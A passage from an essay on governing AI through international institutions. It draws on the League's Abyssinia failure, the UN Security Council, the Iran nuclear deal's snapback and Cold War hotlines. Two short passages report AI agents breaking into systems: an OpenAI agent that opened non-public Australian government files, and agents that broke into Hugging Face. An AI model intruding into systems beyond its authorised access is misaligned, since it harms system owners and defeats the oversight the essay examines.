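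Britain and France had a stronger reason to avoid an oil embargo. They wanted Italy's help against Germany, and Mussolini let them know that he would treat an embargo as an act of war. The British navy would have done most of the fighting, and Britain did not want to lose ships that it might soon need against Germany or Japan. In December the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, and the French premier, Pierre Laval, secretly drafted a plan to end the war by giving Italy much of Abyssinia. Newspapers published it, and Hoare resigned after a public outcry.

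Italian troops took the capital, Addis Ababa, in May 1936, and the League lifted its sanctions in July. The exiled emperor, Haile Selassie, told the Assembly that the fault lay with members who had not kept their word, not with the principle of collective security. The record largely supports him. The members had identified the aggressor in about a week, and Italy was weak enough for them to stop. According to Hitler's interpreter, Mussolini later said that an oil embargo would have forced him to withdraw within a week. This second-hand claim is probably exaggerated, given the experts' estimate, but an embargo in November would have had nearly six months to work before the capital fell. Britain and France valued Italy's friendship more than Abyssinia's survival, but Italy moved closer to Germany anyway.

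### How the Security Council decides

The founders of the UN concluded that a promise by every state would mean little unless the strongest states were ready to act on it. They gave decisions about war to a Security Council, which now has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. The General Assembly, in which every UN member has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms.

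Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council first determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 41 then allows it to order measures without armed force, such as trade embargoes, cutting communications and breaking off diplomatic relations. If the Council thinks these would be inadequate, or have proved so, Article 42 allows it to act with air, sea or land forces.

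UN members must carry out the Security Council's decisions, whereas each member of the League judged for itself whether another had broken the Covenant. But fighting has remained voluntary, because no state ever concluded an agreement under Article 43 of the UN Charter to place troops at the Council's disposal. The Council therefore relies on willing states, which it authorises to use force.

Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, non-procedural decisions of the Security Council need nine votes and no veto. By long practice, a permanent member's abstention does not count as a veto. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council only recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. A permanent member accused of aggression can therefore vote on such measures in its own case, which Italy could not do in the League in 1935.

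At the San Francisco conference of 1945, smaller states, led by Australia, tried to narrow the veto. The great powers answered that there would be no organisation without it. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, tore up a copy of the draft Charter in front of the other delegates to show them what defeating the veto would do.

The Council is therefore a directorate inside a universal body. The five permanent members need the votes of at least four elected members to pass a measure, so any seven members can block one by withholding their votes. But each of the five can veto any substantive measure alone. This gives them more protection than members of the Concert of Europe had, since Concert members could act over another's objection, as four of them did over Egypt in 1840. The five can also legally bind outsiders, which the Concert could not. The other 188 UN members accepted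 this when they ratified the Charter, though the choice Connally presented, between the veto and no Charter, was hardly free.

### Korea, Kuwait and Ukraine

The Council has authorised a large war against an invader only twice. When North Korea attacked South Korea on 25 June 1950, the Council found a breach of the peace the same day. Two days later it recommended that members help the South, and in July it asked them to place their forces under an American commander. The Soviet Union, which backed North Korea, would have vetoed these resolutions, but its delegate had been boycotting the Council since January to protest the Nationalist government in Taiwan holding China's seat. After he returned in August, the Council could do little more about the war.

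After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Security Council acted with all five permanent members present. It found a breach of the peace within a day and imposed a nearly complete trade embargo four days later. In November it authorised member states to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. The Soviet Union, which had armed Iraq for years, voted in favour, and China abstained. Cuba and Yemen voted against, and the United States soon cut its aid to Yemen. An American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait by the end of February.

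After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a draft Security Council resolution deploring the aggression and demanding a withdrawal received eleven votes, two more than it needed, but Russia vetoed it. China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. The General Assembly then condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5, but it can only recommend action. Some states voluntarily imposed sanctions on Russia or armed Ukraine, while many others kept trading with Russia.

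The League's members could have punished Italy for invading Abyssinia but chose not to. A large majority of UN members agreed that Russia was the aggressor in Ukraine, but Russia had nuclear weapons and a veto in the Security Council. The veto was perhaps not the main obstacle, because few governments would have gone to war with Russia even if the Council had asked them to. Some defenders of the veto argue that it is meant for this situation, since it keeps the UN from voting itself into a war between great powers. That is a sensible safeguard, but it leaves the victim to find its own allies.

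### Do institutions restrain great powers?

The success over Kuwait encouraged scholars to ask whether collective security might work after the Cold War. Charles Kupchan, who later co-wrote the 2021 plan for a global concert, made the case for it with Clifford Kupchan in *Concerts, Collective Security, and the Future of Europe* (1991). They proposed that a small group of major powers guide a wider body to which all European states belonged. The small group would act quickly and forcefully, and the wider body would keep the other states informed and involved. They did not defend the pure version of collective security, in which every member must automatically fight for every other.

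The Kupchans gave two main reasons why this would be safer than each state looking after itself. First, under ordinary balancing, an aggressor can hope to face only the countries it directly threatens. If others have promised in advance to join in, it should expect to face much greater strength, even if some break the promise. Second, regular meetings would reassure states that have no aggressive plans. Governments often arm because they cannot tell what a neighbour intends, and shared information would make such mistakes rarer. The Kupchans thought this possible only when no single state could defy all the rest and the major powers broadly agreed on what a stable order looked like.

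John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, replied in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions have very little independent effect, because the strongest states create them to serve their own interests and ignore them when those interests change. Collective security asks states to trust one another with their survival, he argued, but the theory never explains how states that fear one another would come to do so. He also objected on practical grounds that it is often hard to tell aggressor from victim, that governments are reluctant to punish old friends, and that a promise to defend everyone can turn a local war into a general one. He accepted that concerts can exist, but thought that a concert reflects the balance of power among its members and lasts only while none of them has reason to challenge that balance, so its existence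 doesn't show that an institution restrained them.

*The Promise of Collective Security* (1995), the Kupchans' reply to Mearsheimer, argued that he had attacked the ideal version of collective security and not the one they proposed. It also argued that little would be lost if the system failed, because states could fall back on ordinary balancing. Mearsheimer worried that a state that had relied on the system might not have enough time or weapons left to balance, and Abyssinia's fate makes that worry hard to dismiss.

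Both sides can explain part of what happened over Kuwait. Mearsheimer's theory easily explains the coalition, since the United States had the means to fight and an interest in the region's oil, and no other great power stood in its way. It explains less well why Washington put effort into winning votes on the Council. The US Senate approved the war by only 52 votes to 47, in a resolution that referred to the Council's authorisation, and that authorisation may well have decided the vote. An institution that can move a few votes in a hesitant legislature has some effect, though much less than supporters of collective security hope. For AI, this suggests that a council of great powers could help governments do what they were already inclined to do, such as warn each other of accidents, but would be much less likely to stop a government that saw a decisive advantage in going ahead.

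### The Security Council and AI

The UN Security Council held its first three formal meetings on AI in July 2023, December 2024 and September 2025. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes broad agreement that AI could both help and threaten peace, but less agreement on whether the Council was the right place to address it. Some members wanted the Council to anticipate new threats, while others preferred the General Assembly and specialised forums. Russia worried that the Council would pre-empt existing talks on cyber security and autonomous weapons.

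On 23 September 2026 France used its turn as the Security Council's president to convene a meeting on frontier AI. It was the first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France justified the subject by arguing that AI makes knowledge useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier to obtain.

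Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, briefed the members. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman asked for common standards for measuring what frontier systems can do, fast ways to report and classify incidents, and secure channels for sharing information about threats. Amodei wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, beginning with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to test frontier models. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for a common definition of an AI incident. Most of these proposals need specialists with a permanent office, and the Council's power to order an embargo would add little.

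The permanent members disagreed on what should follow. France wanted rules and a global mechanism within the UN. In *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026), Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, called for rigorous testing and for governments to see what AI companies are doing. He also promised to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, report that Russia's deputy representative wanted each state to decide its own controls, and wanted any dialogue to take place between governments and proceed by consensus.

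Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, told other governments to legislate for their own people (News, *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence*, 2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, favoured cross-border cooperation but criticised "certain major Powers" for seeking a technological monopoly (dpa-AFX, *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). The two leading AI powers were then preparing their own agreement on incidents, which suggests that they objected less to coordination than to coordinating in front of other countries.

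On the same day, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and opened files that were not public (The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). Any UN member may bring such a matter to the Security Council. But Australia would need to convince nine members that the intrusion threatened international peace to obtain binding measures, and the United States could veto them. Australia is also an American ally, so it would probably rather raise the matter privately.

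The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* argues that the Council was designed for identifiable actors and conduct attributable to them, while AI incidents may involve private companies and systems that outsiders cannot easily observe. It also finds that the Council has not settled when AI would constitute a threat to the peace under Article 39. This problem is less serious than it appears, because the Council can find a threat to the peace without an aggressor, as it did in 2014 with the Ebola epidemic in West Africa.

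The Council has even made general rules on this basis. Resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously in 2004, obliges every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution could require every state to prohibit using AI to build biological weapons, much as Amodei suggested. It would suit the permanent members, since it would restrain other actors more than themselves. Several governments complained in 2004 that the Council's fifteen members were legislating for everyone, and they would have more reason to complain if the new rules also restricted who could use advanced models.

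The Center judges that the permanent members do not currently agree enough to create a new Council body on AI. It judges a new agenda item the same way, which seems too pessimistic because adding one is a procedural vote and cannot be vetoed. The Center prefers smaller steps, such as regular briefings on AI and using the expert groups that already monitor sanctions. It also hopes that phrases such as "meaningful human control" will gradually become customary law as states repeat them. This is possible, but customary law also depends on what states do, and a state that objects from the start can usually claim that the new rule does not bind it.

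### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 26 August 2025. The panel has 40 members from all regions, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. It reports once a year to the Global Dialogue, an annual meeting that alternates between Geneva and New York. The first meeting took place in Geneva in July 2026.

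| | What it can decide | What it cannot decide |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council | That an AI incident threatens the peace, and what every state must do about it | Anything of substance that a permanent member votes against |
| General Assembly | What to recommend to governments, and which UN bodies to create | Rules or sanctions that bind its members |
| Scientific panel | What it considers the evidence on AI's risks and benefits to be | What governments or developers should be made to do |
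| Global Dialogue | What to discuss and which common positions to encourage | Standards that anyone has to follow |

The panel has moved faster than UN bodies usually do. By September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it had published an account of how they did it. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that the panel also warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". A shared account of an incident could help governments agree on whether it was an accident, but its usefulness depends on how much the developer discloses, and the Assembly cannot order a company to open its records.

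The Dialogue's main advantage is its broad membership, which includes many countries that have had little say over AI systems their citizens already use. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* reports that delegates from Somalia and Sierra Leone have complained that AI's uneven spread leaves vulnerable nations at risk. With so many members, however, the Dialogue will struggle to settle anything quickly. According to a commentary in UN Today, a binding worldwide regime is not close, and a coalition of major powers that agrees on risk thresholds and incident reporting is more realistic.

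UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants the two bodies to lead to something firmer. On 24 November 2026 he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wants them to work towards a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight". He added that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities bear the greatest responsibility. The great powers made a similar claim about their own responsibility in 1945 when they asked for the veto.

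### An inspectorate for AI

The most familiar model for such oversight is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which since 1957 has promoted civilian nuclear power and checked that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Guterres and others suggested an equivalent for AI in 2023. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discussed a body that would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance.

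*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out a more detailed version, in which an International AI Agency would copy three of the IAEA's tasks: setting safety standards, monitoring whether developers follow them, and sharing the technology's benefits. Belfield expects the agency to grow in stages. National AI safety institutes would first test new models and learn to share their results, and governments would turn the best methods into common standards. Monitoring could begin by comparing what companies had promised with what they had published. Later the agency might use cryptographic methods to check remotely whether chips were being used for an undeclared training run, and eventually send auditors into data centres.

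Critics of the comparison have said that software, unlike uranium, is intangible. Belfield replies that training a frontier model requires huge data centres, which are hard to hide, and that many steps in producing advanced chips depend on only one to three companies. He acknowledges that the plan would be much weaker if developers no longer needed so much computation. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Inspectors could therefore be watching the newest models while older but still dangerous ones become cheap enough for many groups to train.

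The agency would need three things from the great powers. The first is permission to inspect, for which the nuclear case is a poor guide. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers, also the permanent members of the Security Council, are exempt, although they have voluntarily opened some civilian sites. The IAEA therefore mostly inspects weaker states. An AI agency that exempted the United States and China would miss nearly all the AI development that matters. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, though they think the great powers may share an interest in safety.

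Countries would also need an incentive to join the agency. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules. This could attract a country such as Brazil, which has to buy its chips abroad, but it gives the United States little reason to join, since American companies design most of those chips. China might want the access, but it would have to trust a system whose main suppliers already restrict what it can buy.

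Finally, someone would have to act when the inspectors found a violation. The IAEA can report a country to the Security Council, which is how Iran came under UN sanctions in 2006. But the United States or China would veto action on a report about its own data centres. Belfield proposes starting with like-minded governments, whose safety institutes already cooperate, and bringing in others over time. The early stages would be feasible without China, but until China joined, the agency would inspect the developers whose governments worried its members least.

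## The Iran nuclear agreement as a small-group arrangement with enforcement

One difficulty in planning an AI inspectorate is deciding who acts when inspectors report a violation. In 2015 a small group of powers found an answer for Iran's nuclear programme. The five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the European Union agreed with Iran on limits to the programme, and created a rule that let UN sanctions return even if Russia or China objected. Iran kept to the main limits for more than three years. The agreement began to break down after the United States withdrew, and the group had no penalty for members that left.

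A small group of major powers, acting as a modern directorate, negotiated the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with Iran, and the Security Council then made parts of it binding on every UN member. Iran took part in the talks and consented to the agreement, but Israel and Saudi Arabia, which had the most to fear from an Iranian bomb, did not take part.

### What Iran and the powers promised

Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise its share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent, most power stations need 3 to 5 percent, and weapons usually need about 90 percent. The early stages take the most effort, so a country that has reached 20 percent has done most of the work needed to reach 90. Limiting the enrichment level and the size of the stockpile therefore gives other governments time to react. American officials estimated in 2015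 that Iran could produce enough material for one bomb in two or three months, and that the agreement's limits would lengthen this to at least a year.

The text attached to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015) contains these main limits, which ran from January 2016:

| Subject | Limit or measure | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | At most 3.67 percent uranium-235 | 15 years |
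| Stockpile | At most 300 kg of uranium gas at that level, or the equivalent | 15 years |
| Natanz, the main enrichment plant | At most 5,060 centrifuges, all of the oldest type | 10 years |
| Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | No enrichment and no nuclear material | 15 years |
| Centrifuge parts | Inspectors count and track the rotor tubes | 20 years |
| Uranium ore concentrate | Inspectors monitor all of it | 25 years |

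IAEA inspectors could visit Natanz and Fordow every day, and they used electronic seals on stored equipment and instruments that measured enrichment as it happened. If they suspected secret work elsewhere, Iran had 14 days to satisfy them. If it failed to, a Joint Commission of the eight participants had seven days to advise on what Iran should do, and Iran had three more days to do it.

Five votes were enough in the Commission, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could together outvote Iran, Russia and China. Without the United States, the other four would have needed a vote from Russia, China or Iran.

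In return, the UN, the EU and the United States lifted their nuclear-related sanctions. The US administration promised not to reintroduce the ones it had lifted. Iran stated that it would treat their return as grounds to stop performing its commitments, in whole or in part.

### How snapback worked

Russia or China could normally have vetoed new sanctions on Iran. The negotiators avoided this by reversing the question. The Council would vote on whether to keep the old sanctions lifted, and they would return if the vote failed. This rule, known as snapback, had five steps:

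1. A participant that thought another was breaking the agreement complained to the Joint Commission, which had 15 days to settle the matter. Foreign ministers, a three-person advisory board or both then had another 15 days, and the Commission had up to five more to consider the board's opinion.
2. If this failed and the participant thought the breach amounted to "significant non-performance", it could notify the Security Council, which started a 30-day clock.
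3. Any Council member could propose a resolution to continue the relief. If nobody did so within ten days, the Council's president had to.
4. The Council voted before the 30 days ended. A permanent member that had made the complaint could veto the resolution.
5. If the resolution failed, six earlier resolutions applied again from midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day.

*Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, from The Procedure of the UN Security Council, calls the mechanism "novel". Russia and China made a real concession by giving up, for ten years, the power to shield Iran from these sanctions. Germany could also start the process, but it had no veto to guarantee the result.

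Snapback would restore all six resolutions at once, however small the breach, and Iran had warned that it might then abandon the agreement. The penalty could also fall only on Iran. If Iran had taken a complaint about American sanctions to the Council and the vote had failed, Iran itself would have been penalized.

### The American withdrawal

The IAEA confirmed in January 2016 that Iran had taken the first steps. Iran had shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, put most of its centrifuges into storage and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. In later reports, the agency found that Iran was keeping within the limits on enrichment and stockpiles. Twice in 2016, Iran slightly exceeded a limit on heavy water, a liquid that some reactors need, and corrected this both times.

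President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions over the following six months. He objected that its limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or support for armed groups abroad. He did not need a finding from the inspectors or a vote by the other participants to withdraw.

The other members wanted to keep the agreement but could not replace what Iran had lost. The United States threatened to shut foreign companies out of its financial system if they traded with Iran, and most large European firms left. The EU forbade its companies to obey the American sanctions, with little effect. Britain, France and Germany set up a company to handle trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction before they closed it in 2023.

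Iran waited a year and then broke the limits in stages. In July 2019 it exceeded the 300 kg cap and the 3.67 percent ceiling. After it dropped its last limit on centrifuges in January 2020, the three European governments opened the dispute process, apparently to save the agreement. Iran enriched to 20 percent in January 2021, ended the additional inspections in February and reached 60 percent in April. Talks under President Biden failed to restore the agreement.

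In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback itself. It argued, in a letter that the United Nations (2020) circulated, that it had left only a "non-binding political arrangement" and that the resolution still named it as a participant with the right to restore sanctions. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, and its president took no action. The group could therefore stop a former member from using snapback, but this did little harm to the United States, because its own sanctions were already hurting Iran more than the UN's had.

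The agreement's enforcement was designed for a group of strong states to use against a weaker one. Punishing the United States would have required the other parties to sanction the world's largest economy. An AI agreement between the United States and China would have this problem from the start, because the states setting the limits would also have to follow them.

### The strikes and the return of sanctions

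On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, largely because Iran had not explained nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

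Britain, France and Germany notified the Security Council on 28 August, less than two months before snapback was due to expire. They had offered to delay if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. On 19 September, the Council voted on whether to continue sanctions relief. Four members supported it and nine opposed it, so it failed without a veto. Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) describes a subsequent proposal by China and Russia for an extension to April 2026, which also failed. The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September.

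The procedure had worked as intended, but Russia and China did not accept the result. In October they and Iran wrote to the Council that the Europeans had "ceased to perform" their own commitments and so had no standing to complain. This argument had some basis, since the Europeans had kept sanctions in 2023 that they were due to lift, although Iran was far over its limits by then. Opponents also argued that the Europeans had skipped the agreement's dispute process. The Europeans answered, in a letter summarised by the United Nations (2025), that they had activated that process in January 2020.

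Snapback could restore the legal duty to apply UN sanctions, but it could not make China, Iran's main oil customer, comply. It also came late. Iran had already been under American sanctions for seven years, so the return of UN sanctions was less of a threat, and the inspectors had already left because of the bombing.

### The war of 2026

By February 2026 the IAEA could not establish how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva that month but did not reach a deal. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Their stated reasons changed but included preventing an Iranian bomb. Iran attacked American bases and allies in the region and blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil.

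A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June did not bring a lasting peace. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) treats the memorandum as the end of the war, but fighting resumed in July. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports an American strike on an Iranian missile site as late as 17 November. Trump had said five days earlier that he did not need a deal. In early December the talks were still deadlocked and the United States was still blockading Iranian ports, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

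The inspections have not recovered since June 2025 either. The only 2026 visit to an Iranian nuclear site that the agency has recently reported was to the Bushehr power station in September. That month its board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran replied that it could not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)).

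The missing material is much closer to weapons grade than anything the agreement allowed. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran's stock of 60 percent material came to 440.9 kg by the agency's reckoning, according to a Reuters dispatch in Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026). That would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The agency and Western governments believe most of it survived, although the strikes probably destroyed or badly damaged the three plants then enriching uranium.

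### Was the agreement too weak to last?

Critics had predicted failure long before 2018. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the US Congress in March 2015 that the deal would leave Iran with much of its nuclear equipment and that the main restrictions would end in about a decade. On this view, Iran could keep to every limit and then legally build a much larger programme. Others distrusted the inspections because Iran could delay access to a suspected site for more than three weeks. In 2018 Israel published records of Iran's earlier weapons work and said they proved that Iran had lied about it.

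The dates support the critics' point about enforcement. Snapback was due to expire in October 2025, while the limits on enrichment and stockpiles were to last until January 2031. For the more than five years in between, the Council would have needed agreement among its permanent members to punish a breach. The centrifuge cap would have ended in January 2026.

But none of these limits had expired when the United States withdrew, and Iran's large breaches came afterwards, so the prediction that Iran would wait for the limits to end was never tested. Both sides should still accept that the agreement was politically weak, because it was not a treaty and majorities in both houses of Congress opposed it in 2015. A new president could therefore end the sanctions relief that his predecessor had promised would last. A US-China agreement on AI that depended only on two presidents would have the same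 weakness.

The strikes are weak evidence that force would have worked better than the agreement. They destroyed equipment the agreement had left in place, but they also ended the inspections that could show where the uranium was.

### Counting uranium and counting chips

Nuclear inspectors monitor materials they can weigh and count. Under the agreement, they could track uranium from the ore onwards, and any that left one building had to appear in another or in the accounts. Inspectors could also count things in data centres, above all AI chips. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore take about 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or 30,000 chips running for roughly three months. Inspectors who knew how many chips a site held, and how long they had run, could calculate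 the largest training run possible there and roughly check the result against the site's electricity use.

Inspectors would learn much less from the chips about what a developer had made. An enrichment plant has one main product, and an instrument can measure its enrichment level as a percentage. A developer can use the same chips to train a model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather, and no instrument measures how dangerous the resulting model is. Testers can look for particular abilities but may miss others. A developer can also copy a model's weights to another country while the original stays where inspectors expect it, so their records would show nothing missing.

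Time and secrecy also make the comparison harder. Defenders of the 24-day access rule argued that uranium leaves traces that inspectors can find long after a room is cleaned, but a developer could erase files in minutes. Reading the weights or training code would show more than counting chips, but it would expose the secrets that companies and governments most want to protect. The United States and China would probably find it easier to begin with chip counts, seals and power meters, though even these require regular visits. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, and in Iran the agency has missed them for well over a year (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, 2026). A chip inventory that old might still be accurate for most of the hardware, but it would reveal almost nothing about the models.

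## Hotlines and incident agreements between rival powers

Inspections take weeks or months, but in a crisis a government may have only hours to find out what a rival is doing. Washington and Moscow were poorly equipped for this during the Cuban missile crisis. On 26 October 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy offering to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. According to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode the 3,000-word letter. The historian Serhii Plokhy says in the JFK Library's *Black Saturday* that translating, encoding and deciphering such a letter could take up to 24 hours.

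The delay mattered because Khrushchev changed his terms. By the next morning, before Kennedy had answered the first letter, he also wanted American missiles out of Turkey. Kennedy's advisers could not tell whether Khrushchev had decided to ask for more or had lost control of his government. When Khrushchev finally agreed to withdraw the missiles, the Soviets broadcast his message by radio as well as sending it through diplomats. The CIA's *Message from Moscow* describes how American monitors translated the broadcast and got it to the White House before the diplomatic copy arrived.

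### The 1963 hotline

The economist Thomas Schelling suggested a direct line between Washington and Moscow in 1958, and the United States formally proposed one in April 1962, six months before the Cuban Missile Crisis. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) explains that the talks stalled until the crisis made the need obvious. The two governments signed the agreement in June 1963 and opened the line on 30 August.

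The main text of the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) is a few sentences long. Each government promised to keep its end of the link working and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. The link was for "time of emergency", which the text does not define. FAS's *Hot Line Agreements* quotes a December 1962 proposal in which the United States considered it neither necessary nor desirable to list the situations in advance.

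The hotline carried text rather than speech because its designers feared that a leader on the telephone might lose his temper or phrase something badly, and that an interpreter might make it worse. Writing also gave both sides time to think. Each government wrote in its own language and the receiver translated. Both sides used a commercial Norwegian encryption machine, so neither had to reveal its own secret methods.

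The Washington end of the line was in the Pentagon, where small military teams worked eight-hour shifts around the clock. The Moscow operators were civilians. When a real message arrived, the Americans locked the doors of the terminal room and took orders directly from the president. In *Hotline, now 50 years old, continues to promote dialog with Russians*, Vergun (2013) interviewed Glenn Nordin, a translator on one of the first teams. Operators tested the line every hour, and Nordin sent passages from a school geography book because they could not offend anyone. The tests were useful because a Danish bulldozer and a Finnish farmer's plough both cut the cable, and a radio link had to serve as backup.

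### The hotline in the 1967 war

Leaders first used the line in a crisis when Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan on 5 June 1967. A message from the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, reached Washington at 7:59 that morning, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The notes to *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967) show that President Johnson's reply reached Moscow at 8:59, two minutes after the Pentagon sent it. The two sides exchanged 20 messages in six days.

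The best example of the line's value came on 8 June, when Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty. American carriers sent aircraft to help it. Soviet crews in the Mediterranean could have mistaken these aircraft for the start of an American attack on Egypt, so Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin where the aircraft were going and why. Kosygin, who had not yet heard about the attack, passed the message on to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

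Two days later, as Israeli troops advanced into Syria, Kosygin used the same line to warn that the Soviet Union would take whatever action was necessary, "including military", if Israel did not stop. The leaders exchanged six messages in little more than three hours. Johnson moved American warships closer to Syria but did not threaten Kosygin in return. Israel stopped, and the crisis ended that day.

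Simon and Simon are therefore cautious about Johnson's later claim that the line had eased the crisis. They credit the calm American reply, more than the line, with preventing a clash on 10 June. They also found that Soviet diplomats could not keep up with the hotline. On 6 June Kosygin's message went out about ten hours after the Soviet leadership had apparently agreed on its content. That afternoon a deputy foreign minister had to telephone New York on an open line because the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations was waiting for instructions. A hotline between leaders is of limited use if the officials who carry out their decisions hear about them hours later.

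### Agreements on accidents and encounters

The next agreements said more about when a government had to send a warning and what its forces should do. The 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war required the United States and the Soviet Union to guard their weapons against accidental or unauthorised use. Each had to notify the other at once of:

- an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could create a risk of nuclear war;
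- unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create such a risk.

Each side also had to give advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond its own territory toward the other. If a weapon was involved in an accident, its owner had to try to make it harmless or destroy it. The agreement named the hotline as the main channel for urgent messages.

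This set a threshold for notification, but each government had to judge for itself whether an event could lead to war. A government embarrassed by an accident might well decide that the accident could not. An AI agreement with similar wording would leave the same decision to the country whose developer had lost control of an agent.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with a more frequent danger. American and Soviet warships followed one another closely, and their crews sometimes aimed guns at the other ship or steered across its path. In May 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American carrier.

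Under the agreement, ships watching the other side's vessels had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision and not hinder a formation's movements. Ships manoeuvring in sight of each other had to signal their actions with agreed flags, sounds or lights. Captains could not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, launch objects towards it or shine searchlights on its bridge. Pilots could not simulate attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them. The Soviet negotiators had also wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans refused. The agreement took effect when it was signed on 25 May 1972, according to the State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* (1972).

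The American and Soviet navies reported incidents to each other through naval attachés, officers posted at their embassies. Once a year, delegations from both navies met privately to review the incidents. The officers could show photographs, complain and sometimes admit a mistake without a minister having to defend it in public. They kept meeting after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, although a quarrel over the killing of an American officer in East Germany delayed the 1985 session.

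Incidents at sea apparently became much less common. Commonly cited US Navy figures show more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year soon after the agreement. These figures are weak evidence on their own, because one of the parties did the counting and relations between the two governments were better in the early 1970s anyway. The record of the 1980s is more convincing, because relations had deteriorated badly by then. In 1985 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, who was hostile to the Soviet Union, still described incidents as far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Serious accidents continued, however, and in 1984 a Soviet submarine collided with the American carrier Kitty Hawk.

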